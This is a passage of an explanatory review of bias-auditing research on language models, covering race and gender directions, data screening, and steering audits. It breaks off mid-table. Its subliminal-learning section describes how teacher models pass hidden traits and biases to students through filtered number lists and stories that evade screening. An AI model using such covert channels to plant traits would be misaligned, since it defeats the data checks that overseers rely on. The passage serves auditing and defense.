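The subspaces were much larger than a single direction, with 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in Llama. Nguyen and Tan chose these sizes because they reduced bias best, and smaller subspaces needed more training examples, so the sizes don't show how many dimensions are needed to represent race. Because the subspaces are this large, their success isn't evidence for a single race direction.

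To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's position in the race subspace with the average over all races. This lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, and raised acceptance rates by 5 points or less. Deleting the subspace worked better in admissions, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. In Llama, averaging made hiring more biased. The score rose from 26.8 to 37.8, as acceptance of White names rose from 50% to 85% and acceptance of Asian names fell from 83% to 20%.

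### From one decision to another

Nguyen and Tan tested transfer by fitting a race subspace in one setting and using it to reduce bias in another. The two settings differed in the task, the profile's layout (free text or a bulleted list), or whether the profile stated the applicant's race. They compared race averaging with deleting a random subspace of the same size and with averaging the whole activation. The table shows Gemma's bias scores and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in acceptance rate.

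| Fitted on | Tested on | Before | Race averaging | Random subspace deleted | Whole activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 4.0 (+6) | 20.7 (−38) |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.9 | 8.3 (0) | 13.3 (−37) | 10.9 (+1) |
| Free text | List | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 6.5 (+23) | 15.2 (−8) |
| List | Free text | 10.9 | 6.4 (+2) | 12.0 (−42) | 7.3 (+5) |
| Names only | Stated race | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 23.0 (−5) | 5.1 (+16) |
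| Stated race | Names only | 12.0 | 4.4 (+12) | 17.4 (−10) | 20.7 (−37) |

In the best-known success, shown in the first row, deleting the admissions subspace cut the hiring score by 63%. But deleting a random subspace cut it by 46%, so much of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model. Deleting the hiring subspace lowered the admissions score but also reversed the preference, so the model favored Black and Latino names over White and Asian ones.

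The free-text subspace failed when the profile was a list, making Gemma reject almost everyone, but the list subspace worked reasonably well on free text. Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling. None of the subspaces usefully reduced Llama's bias in a new setting, and in one test Llama accepted every applicant.

Reducing bias is also an easier test than swapping one race for another, since disturbing part of the race signal may be enough to reduce bias. When Nguyen and Tan tested swaps, the admissions subspace did worse on hiring than the hiring subspace did. The hiring subspace was close to chance on admissions, and the free-text subspace did no better on lists than a random subspace.

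When only names indicated race, Gemma favoured White applicants, but when the profile stated race, it admitted 19% of White applicants and 71% of Latino ones. A direction could therefore identify White applicants correctly in both settings while its link to the decision reversed, so auditors need to test separately whether the concept and the bias transfer.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) found a related pattern for gender, in which measured bias varied by language, task and the combination of the two. A direction that doesn't predict bias in a new setting may still be working correctly, because the bias may be absent there.

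### From one labelled dataset to another

Transfer can also fail when an auditor only wants to read a protected attribute from text. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. A concept activation vector is the direction a linear classifier learns from labelled text. A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict the attribute along with another label, such as a person's occupation. A bias subspace is found by comparing the average embeddings of words chosen to represent each group, so it needs no labelled dataset.

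They measured the first two methods with F1, which combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. On BIOS, a set of biographies labelled by gender, concept activation vectors scored 0.91 when they came from BIOS itself and 0.45 when they came from other datasets. Bottleneck models fell from 0.92 to 0.11. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, both methods started much lower and fell to about 0.22 with other datasets.

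A score of 0.11 is too low for random guessing, which would score about 0.5 if the biographies were evenly split by gender. The most likely explanation is that the model rarely detected either gender. Most Jigsaw comments have no identity label, so a classifier trained on them would learn that such labels are rare. The direction may still have ranked the biographies sensibly, with the cutoff in the wrong place.

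Some of the other failures occur because labels mean different things in different datasets. Vectors for race scored only 0.08 on a set of tweets because they came from texts that mentioned racial groups, while the tweets' labels marked whether the author wrote in African American English. There is no obvious reason to expect a direction for text that mentions Black people to detect who wrote it.

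Bias subspaces do not depend on one dataset's labels in this way, and Schröder and colleagues suggest they might generalise better. The subspaces gave better estimates for marginalised groups than for majority groups, but performed poorly on texts that mentioned both men and women. None of the three methods produced convincing results without further work.

A more flexible classifier doesn't solve the problem either. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared linear classifiers with small neural networks on eight datasets. The linear classifiers were slightly better overall, and the networks didn't generally transfer better to new datasets. The exception was networks trained on Jigsaw, which is 10 to 20 times larger than two of the other datasets. Jigsaw labels any mention of a group, while those two label only the groups that hate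 speech targets, so what counts as an example differs even between these closely related datasets.

### "Us" and "them"

If one direction served many stereotypes, the model might also process them through the same parts. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for a general bias, the tendency to write more positively about "us" than "them". They compared the probabilities of positive and negative words after 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so ___", then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the result.

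They report that the bias is localised. In GPT-2 Small, for example, removing the top 5% of connections lowered their measure of contribution by at least 90%. But disrupting the top 5% in a separate test reduced the bias itself by only 5.7%. Disrupting the top 1% of connections reduced bias by 3% to 36% across four models, compared with 2% to 10% for random connections. The chosen connections matter more than random ones, but most of the bias remained in every model.

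Positivity towards "us" and negativity towards "them" used partly different connections. The 300 most important connections for each bias overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama 2 7B and 33% in Llama 3 8B. Chance overlap would be below 1%, so the two biases share many connections even in Llama 3. This doesn't show whether they share a direction, because two different connections can add to the same direction.

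The lists also changed when Prama and colleagues trained the models further. After training on Shakespeare, Llama 2 kept only 2% of its top connections for "us", while GPT-2 Small kept 92%. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its top connections for "us" but 84% of those for both groups combined. Small shifts in scores may greatly change a list of 300 drawn from more than half a million connections, so these changes are weaker evidence of instability than they seem, but they are still a good reason to repeat an analysis after any further training.

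The evidence that the bias is entangled with general language ability is the least convincing. Prama and colleagues proposed that it would be a sign of entanglement if disrupting the top connections did more damage than disrupting random ones. But in Llama 2, disrupting the top 1% of connections lowered performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 64%, while disrupting random connections lowered it by 66%. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting random connections did vastly more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The method seems to harm the model whichever connections it disrupts.

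### Combined attributes

An auditor with one direction for race and another for gender also needs to know whether the two together capture the model's biased associations with Black women. They do if the model adds the two signals together, but separate audits of race and gender would miss any associations specific to the combination.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age and then asked for five films. They measured the change each hint caused in the model's activations compared with a neutral conversation. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, they could reliably reconstruct the combined change from the changes for the separate hints. This suggests that the models don't need a separate direction for every combination of attributes.

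In the recommendations, however, two hints together changed the films by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. Some of this shortfall may be an artefact, since five films leave limited room for change and the sum counts any random variation twice. But a few interactions were real. In Llama 3 8B, replacing White hints with Black ones raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 26 percentage points when the other hints were female and by 10 when they were male.

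Many audits can mistake separate effects for such interactions. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits flag a group when the model treats it more differently than it treats either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add up, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference (√(3² + 4²)), further than either attribute alone would put her. The usual rule would flag her even though the two attributes don't interact.

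Rahul and colleagues instead predict each group's answers by adding the effects of its separate attributes, and flag only groups whose answers differ reliably from the prediction. They created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six identity attributes and had 13 open models answer questionnaires about them. On average, 3.0% of the 738 pairs of identities interacted, compared with 7.1% under the usual rule. The largest interaction in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation. A second test, which changed the attributes of the same fictional person, also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

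By contrast, *HInter* (2025) found that, for some pairs of attributes, up to 9.7% of the inputs that revealed bias did so only when both attributes changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figure, because two small effects can add up to change an answer when neither would alone.

Models may also ignore one of the attributes. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) asked eight models to answer US opinion surveys as people with particular identities. For personas with two identities, such as Black and Republican, one identity explained the model's errors better than the sum of both in 75% to 81% of cases. In simulations with realistic noise, this figure was 40% for a simulated model that added both identities and 84% for a simulated model that used only one. The language models were especially likely to drop race and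 religion, although the opinions of real people with two identities were close to the sum of both.

So the effects of several attributes may add up in a model's activations even when they don't in its answers, although these studies used different tasks and models. Using one direction per attribute is a reasonable way to start reading activations, but an auditor still has to test combinations of attributes in the model's output.

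### Whether the model or the examples mixed the concepts

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls two features entangled if their directions aren't at right angles, so that moving along one direction also changes the other feature. If an auditor finds that a direction for age also changes gender, the model may link the two, or the link may come from the examples used to find the direction.

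Suppose a model keeps age and gender separate, with age in the first dimension and gender in the second. Old men are at (2, 1), old women at (2, −1), young men at (0, 1) and young women at (0, −1). If the examples compare old men with young women, the difference in means is (2, 2), which is half age and half gender. With equal numbers of men and women in both age groups, the difference is (2, 0), which is age alone.

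Now suppose the model does mix age and gender, and ageing moves everyone by (1.6, 1.2). The balanced examples then give a direction of (0.8, 0.6), which still has a gender component. Balancing the examples therefore helps identify the cause of the mixing. If the mixing disappears, the examples caused it, and if it remains, the model is a more likely cause.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that an age direction in an image generator's text encoder also changed the gender of the people in the images when it was built from examples in which the old people were mostly men. The remedy was to ask for balanced pairs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found a related problem in image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities, where the directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both mostly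 appear in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that such correlations can make a concept look important even if the model never used it.

Directions can also pick up unwanted concepts that are not social. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a difference in means can capture topic, writing style or length, and imbalances can remain even after researchers try to remove them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictions, the models' correct answers nearly always had one label and their mistakes another, so a direction meant to capture better reasoning mostly captured a preference for a label.

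Bias tests can have the same flaw. For some questions, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, so a direction that makes a model answer "unknown" more often would lower its bias score without changing any stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) checks for this by removing the non-committal part of the direction and tracking how often the model gives an answer.

For race, the biased associations probably come both from the examples used to find the directions and from what the model learned. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained classifiers to identify race in clinical notes and looked at which words the classifiers' directions and the related neurons favoured. When the notes stated a patient's race, the words for Black patients included "African" and "blacks". When the notes only implied it, through a patient's language or country of origin, the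 words included "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients whose race was only implied, the words included "Russia" and "Moscow", which looks like a product of the examples, presumably because the notes mention a White patient's language mainly when it isn't English. In a separate dataset of toxic statements, neurons linked to Native Americans favoured words such as "colonial" in all three models. Since the neurons' output vectors are fixed parts of the model, that link is more likely to come from what the model learned.

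The Relations dataset makes it hard to separate gender from status in occupations, because it records only one gender per job, so an auditor can't compare men and women in the same job. If the jobs recorded as male also have higher status, the resulting direction will include status. A better list would match the two groups of jobs on status and pay, which would take many more jobs than the 19 in the dataset.

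## Using directions to inspect training data

A model's activations depend on the text it was trained on, so they should reveal something about that text. This could help an auditor when a developer has released a model's weights but not its training data. If the auditor has the data before training starts, an existing model's activations on it might help predict what training on it would do. Most research on either idea has dealt with facts, character traits or favourite animals, and very little with social bias.

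### Estimating word counts from a finished model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated why some relations have good linear relational embeddings (LREs) and others don't. They suspected that this depends on how often the subject and object appear together in pretraining. To test this, they searched Dolma, the OLMo models' pretraining text of about two trillion tokens, for about 10,000 subjects and objects from 24 factual relations in the Relations dataset.

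Models train on batches of fixed-length sequences, so a document is often split between sequences. Merullo and colleagues therefore rebuilt OLMo's batches and counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same sequence. This took about a day on 900 processors. Unlike a search of the whole dataset, this method gave them the count at any point in training.

They then fitted an LRE for each relation at eight checkpoints and measured its causality score, which is how often edits made with the map work. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the relation's average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often two names appear together therefore seems to matter more than how common either one is.

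Causality was typically above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps, which suggests that exposure matters more than training time. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps. For others, the model usually answered correctly but the map worked poorly. For example, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 0.44, and a star and its constellation had appeared together just 21 times on average.

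Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered text, and they acknowledge that they can't show that frequency causes good maps. Country names, for example, are very common but also few in number, and Rohweder and colleagues found that maps work better when there are few possible answers. With only 24 relations, it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of having few possible answers.

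They also found that maps fitted on examples the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted on examples it got right. If this also holds for stereotypes, an auditor could fit a map without first discarding the occupations where the model disagrees with the recorded gender.

Next, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a name appeared in the pretraining text. Its inputs were the language model's accuracy, the probability it assigned to the right answer, and scores for the LRE, such as faithfulness and causality. For relations left out of its training, about 70% of the forest's estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the LRE scores, it did about 30 percentage points worse.

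The more useful test uses a model whose data the random forest was not trained on. Merullo and colleagues trained it on OLMo 7B and tested it on GPT-J, then did the reverse. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Estimated count | Tested on | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
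| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo 7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The LRE scores clearly helped predict only object counts in GPT-J. Although the figures for pairs are better, always guessing the average does nearly as well because most pairs have similar counts. This is a problem for a bias audit, which would require estimating how often "nurse" appears with "she" rather than how often "she" appears overall.

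Individual estimates can be very wrong. The random forest estimated that "Australia" occurs 2,986,989 times in GPT-J's training data, close to the true count of 3,582,602. But it estimated 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, about 346 times the true count of 2,817. For Princess Diana, who appears 27,094 times, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

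### What a bias version would have to count

Merullo and colleagues left out the bias relations because factual relations are much easier to count accurately. They explain that although models associate "pilot" with men, "pilot" doesn't map to the word "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". A text about France's capital nearly always contains the word "Paris", but a text about a male pilot may use "he", "his" or "Captain James Miller" and never "man".

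They found a correlation of only 0.42 between co-occurrence and causality for eight commonsense relations, and they warn that co-occurrence counts may not track how often a text expresses the relation. For example, a text can explain what a historian does without using the dataset's phrase "researching history".

A bias version would therefore have to count all the words that reveal gender, including pronouns, titles, family words and first names, and check whom they refer to. A training sequence can be several pages long, so many sequences that mention a pilot will also contain "he", often about someone else. Counting only "male" and "female" would be worse, since writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Because most pilots are men, "female pilot" may well be more common than "male pilot".

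The male and female counts would have to stay separate. Suppose "pilot" occurs with 9,000 male references and 1,000 female ones, and "teacher" with 50,000 of each. "Teacher" has ten times as many gendered references, but only "pilot" is skewed toward one gender. The total might determine whether the model develops a usable gender direction, while the balance determines where each occupation falls on it. Merullo and colleagues found thresholds only for the total. Yahia and colleagues compared the balance of co-occurrences with a model's preferences, but measured those preferences with benchmark sentences rather than directions.

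Researchers could use Biderman and colleagues' pronoun swap to test, with little compute, whether the training text causes a gender direction. They would measure the direction before and after the swap to see whether occupations move along it as the pronoun counts change.

### Scoring text before training

An auditor who has the training data can work in the other direction, by checking whether each example would push a model along a known direction. In 2025, Chen and colleagues did this with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe it, the method runs the model on a training prompt twice, once with the response in the dataset and once with the response the model would have written itself. The score, called the projection difference, is:

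score = **v** · (**a** − **a′**)

Here **v** is the direction, **a** is the activation for the dataset's response and **a′** is the activation for the model's own response. Suppose the dataset's response has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own has 2.9. The difference is only 0.1, so training on that example should change little, because the model already answers that way. If the projections in a second example are 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2.0, and training on it is much more likely to change the model. A simpler method, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, uses only the projection of the dataset's response, so it would wrongly rank the first example higher.

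*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, reports that projection differences can flag examples that language-model filters miss. Kowal and colleagues tested the method independently on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by score, removed some, retrained the model, and used another model to rate how "evil" or sycophantic its answers were.

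A small share of the training examples can evidently cause most of a trait. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while the selected examples produced scores roughly ten times as high.

The projection methods became much less reliable when the training text had little in common with the questions used to test the model. On a dataset of maths solutions with mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues' own method, concept influence, did better because it uses gradients to estimate how training on one example would change the direction's signal on other prompts. They show that projection differences approximate this calculation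 if a change to one example's activation carries over unchanged to every other prompt. That assumption is probably weakest when the example and the prompt are very different, such as a maths problem and a question about revenge.

The projection methods are much faster, however. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection differences took 142 and concept influence took 1,170. The vector filter also did best on a set of real conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2 7B on all the conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. That 1.5-point difference in evil scores is small on a scale of 100, and 5% was the best of several fractions tested.

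None of these experiments used a direction for gender or race, and using one would raise another problem. "She was a devoted nurse" and "she was a brilliant engineer" would probably both score high on a gender direction, although only the first fits a stereotype. Subtracting the model's own response wouldn't solve this, because the score would still measure how female a text is, not which occupation it links with women. An auditor would have to score the occupation words separately and compare their averages across the dataset.

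### Predicting the effect of a whole dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict a dataset's effect without choosing a direction first. Before training the model on the dataset, they run it on the examples, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them across examples at every layer. They then add a multiple of these averages to the model's activations while it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If this makes it answer "panda" more often, they predict that training on the dataset would too.

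They tested this on datasets built to give a model a particular preference, after people and language models had removed any example that seemed related to that preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave the target answer.

| Target | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
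| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets, so even a rough prediction is an improvement. The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The prediction for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York City was wrong. Training on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so most of the drop probably came from fine-tuning itself, which the method doesn't simulate.

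The results may also overstate how well the method would work in a real audit, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. An auditor couldn't choose the multiple this way before knowing the outcome of training. Every example in the datasets came from the biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder. The method can't yet identify which examples are responsible, so an auditor could reject a dataset but couldn't fix it by removing those examples.

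### Comparing datasets with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search text for thousands of concepts at once. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the highest value each SAE feature reaches in the document, which gives a list of the concepts present. The reader doesn't have to be the model under audit, since the aim is to describe the text.

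To compare two datasets, the method subtracts how often each feature appears in one from how often it appears in the other. The five largest differences matched the known genres of film descriptions and the known tones of written answers fairly well, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1. On unlabelled data, the method found larger differences than a language model asked to compare the texts, and it cost between an eighth and half as much.

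Researchers can also look for stereotypes within a single dataset by finding pairs of features that appear together unusually often. They measure this with a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) scaled to a maximum of 1, and discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". In a test with artificial patterns, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, this method found every pattern. A language model given the same texts found some patterns when the documents were in one order but missed them when the order changed.

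In 5,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset, features for offensive language appeared together with features for race, gender and religion. This is direct evidence of demographic bias in the dataset, and a separate language model confirmed most of the broader patterns. But comments that object to insults also count toward this overlap, and Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on the comments to see whether it learned the association.

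Researchers have traced a harmless pattern in training data to a model's behaviour. In 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open assistant, features for maths and lists in the prompt appeared together with a feature for "hope" in the response. Many of the maths answers included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use this phrase, especially for maths problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it for coding questions that also had these elements. To test for bias in a similar way, an auditor would look for features for a group in the prompt that appear together with features for a quality in the response, then vary the group and check whether the model's answers change.

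The choice of SAE limits what such a search can find. The one Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features, which a bias auditor might need.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

All these methods assume that the text contains some sign of what a model will learn from it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, challenges this assumption. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment step by step:

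1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues held that numbers transmit a trait only under this condition, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions, works better across models, probably because the teacher's answers keep subtle signs of the preference. People and language models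 can often detect these signs on a close reading.

The amount of data needed to transfer a trait also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found transfer only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), not when they trained all of the student's weights, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, whose rank limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. Feng and colleagues show that training all the weights also transfers a trait if there is enough data. With 25,800 lists, a student trained this way chose "cat" 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the lowest-rank LoRA. With 500,000 lists, both methods transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect. A dataset that looks safe in a small trial could therefore still pass on a trait in a larger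 one.

An audit can also miss the trait if it tests for it in the wrong context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model trained on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves chose wolves about 50% of the time when the conversation began with the standard instructions used in training, but only 13% of the time without them. Before training, it chose wolves 9% of the time. The researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

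Preferences can also shift without any hidden trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that animal preferences moved irregularly even when the teacher had no instruction to prefer any animal. Initially stronger preferences fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 or higher. A fair test therefore needs a second student trained on lists from a neutral teacher.

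*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports the most worrying result for auditors who hope to screen data with directions. When researchers gave the teacher its bias by steering, the gradients of the student's starting model on the data were detectably linked to that bias, but an analysis of activations found no link. If this holds generally, projecting number lists onto a "cat" direction would find nothing, while a slower method based on gradients might work. Wang and colleagues' partial success with activations seems to conflict with this, but two of their targets, Reagan and the United Kingdom, are also standard targets in phantom transfer, so their data may have contained the same kind of subtle signs as phantom transfer data.

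*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds no validated way to screen real models' training data before training unless the auditor already knows which trait to look for. Detection may be easier after training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the weight changes produced by training on several datasets from the same teacher, estimates the direction they share, and exaggerates it until the model starts mentioning the hidden trait in answers on unrelated topics. The auditor doesn't need to guess the trait, but does need to train on the data first.

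Most of these experiments test simple preferences, and only one tests social bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training three open models on text from a biased model raised their bias scores for gender, race, religion and class, even after filters had removed every example that appeared to mention the groups concerned. The text included stories and code, which may hold subtle signs of bias that number lists can't, so the effect could be closer to phantom transfer than to subliminal learning.

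The size of the increase is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues report the highest score reached during training and compare it with the original model's score, not with that of a model trained on text from an unbiased teacher. Their test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, and the score is the model's lean towards stereotyped answers multiplied by its error rate. If the lean stayed at 0.5, a rise in the error rate from 20% to 50% would raise the score from 10 to 25. Some of the increase may therefore come from models becoming worse at answering "unknown".

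## Auditing decisions by moving a model along a direction

Associations inside a model probably do the most harm when the model uses them to make decisions about people. A black-box audit tests for this by changing the person's gender or race in the prompt and comparing the answers. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) keep the prompt neutral and instead steer the model's activations along a gender or race direction while it makes its decision. They then measure how much the answer changes.

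### The six steps

Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and an auditor wants to know whether the ratings depend on gender. The audit has six steps:

1. Establish the context, meaning who uses the model, what information it receives and what it produces.
2. Set a requirement. The rating should be invariant to gender, but it should depend on the applicant's payment history.
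3. Write prompt templates that present realistic applicant profiles, with the gender given as "unknown".
4. Extract a gender vector from a separate set of texts, using the weighted mean difference.
5. Steer the model along this vector in both directions while it rates each applicant, and record the ratings.
6. Fit a line to the ratings and check whether its slope meets the requirement.

The first three steps require judgement. For example, the profiles that Cyberey and colleagues use include marital status and whether the applicant is a foreign worker, and an auditor would have to decide whether a credit rating should be allowed to depend on either.

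### Steering from a neutral point

A profile can hint at gender even when it doesn't state it. If the auditor simply added the same vector to every activation, applicants would start from different points and end at different points. The method therefore brings each activation back to neutral before moving it:

**h′** = **h** − ρ**v** + λk**v**, where ρ = (**h** − **h₀**) · **v**

Here **h** is the activation at one token, **v** is the unit vector for gender, and **h₀** is the average activation for neutral texts. The number ρ is the activation's distance from neutral along the gender direction, and subtracting ρ**v** removes that distance. The coefficient λ sets the new position, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and k converts λ into the units of the model's activations.

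In an invented example with two dimensions, **h** is (5, 4), **h₀** is (2, 3) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between **h** and **h₀** is (3, 1), so ρ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation to (3.44, 1.92), which is neutral on gender. If k is 2, steering with λ = 0.5 then adds (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.04, 2.72).

Cyberey and colleagues calculate k by dividing the range of the projections by the range of the disparity scores. A disparity score is the probability of female words minus that of male words. Each range runs from the 10th percentile of the male-leaning texts to the 90th percentile of the female-leaning ones. If the projections run from −3 to 5 and the disparity scores from −0.8 to 0.8, k is 8 / 1.6 = 5. Setting λ to 1 then moves the activation 5 units from neutral, which should correspond to near-certainty that the text is about a woman.

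### The slope and the threshold

Suppose that steering one applicant's profile gives these probabilities of a "bad credit" rating:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bad credit" | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The sensitivity score is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Because the coefficients average zero, it equals the sum of each coefficient times its probability (y), divided by the sum of the squared coefficients:

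S = Σλy / Σλ² = (−0.33 − 0.16 + 0 + 0.14 + 0.27) / 2.5 = −0.032

The probability of a bad rating falls by 3.2 percentage points for each unit increase in λ, so the model rates the applicant as slightly safer when steering makes the profile more feminine. The real audit uses 11 coefficients, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and fits one line to the results for all applicants.

The model meets an invariance requirement if the size of the slope is no more than a threshold, |S| ≤ ε. Cyberey and colleagues don't give a value for ε, so someone still has to decide how much dependence on gender is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.05, the model in this example would pass, and with 0.01 it would fail.

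A slope near zero doesn't guarantee invariance. If the five probabilities were 0.33, 0.30, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.33, the slope would be exactly zero, although the model would penalise any strong sign of gender. The average slope would also be zero if steering raised the risk rating for half of the applicants and lowered it equally for the other half. An auditor should therefore look at each applicant's curve as well as the average slope.

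The slope also measures probabilities, whereas a bank acts on decisions. In the first example, the probability of "bad credit" never reaches 0.5, so a bank that acted on the more probable answer would approve the loan at every value of λ. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) examines this distinction with black-box tests of six "decision models", language models built to return a probability for each option so that software can act on the top one. Five of the six gave women a significantly higher probability than men of a favourable answer, such as a loan or a visa. The average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and changing "man" to "woman" changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 cases, depending on the model.

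A small but consistent lean can have a much larger effect on decisions than on probabilities. When Havinga asked who wrote a child's phrase with no hint of gender, Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but 89% of its top answers that named one of the two were "girl". A steering audit could therefore also count how many decisions change between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

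### Results on four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tested open models with seven or eight billion weights on four tasks:

- In the judicial task, the model convicts or acquits a defendant, or chooses between life imprisonment and death. The only evidence is something the defendant said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English.
- In the credit task, it rates 1,000 profiles of German bank customers.
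- In the admissions task, which comes from Nguyen and Tan, it decides whether a university should accept an applicant.
- In the medical task, it answers exam questions about a patient whose gender or ethnicity varies. The score is the probability it gives to the correct answer.

The gender vector came from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes and traits. The race vector came from texts in the two dialects, but the judicial task used different sentences.

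On admissions and medical questions, both methods detected little bias in most models. Cyberey and colleagues take this as a sign that steering doesn't exaggerate bias everywhere. On the other two tasks, steering often detected much more bias than prompts did. For Llama 3.1 8B on credit, the score was −0.69 percentage points when the prompt stated the applicant's gender and −5.11 with steering. A negative score means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks.

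The disagreement was greatest for convictions. In this table, positive scores mean more convictions for Black defendants:

| Model | Dialect changed in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
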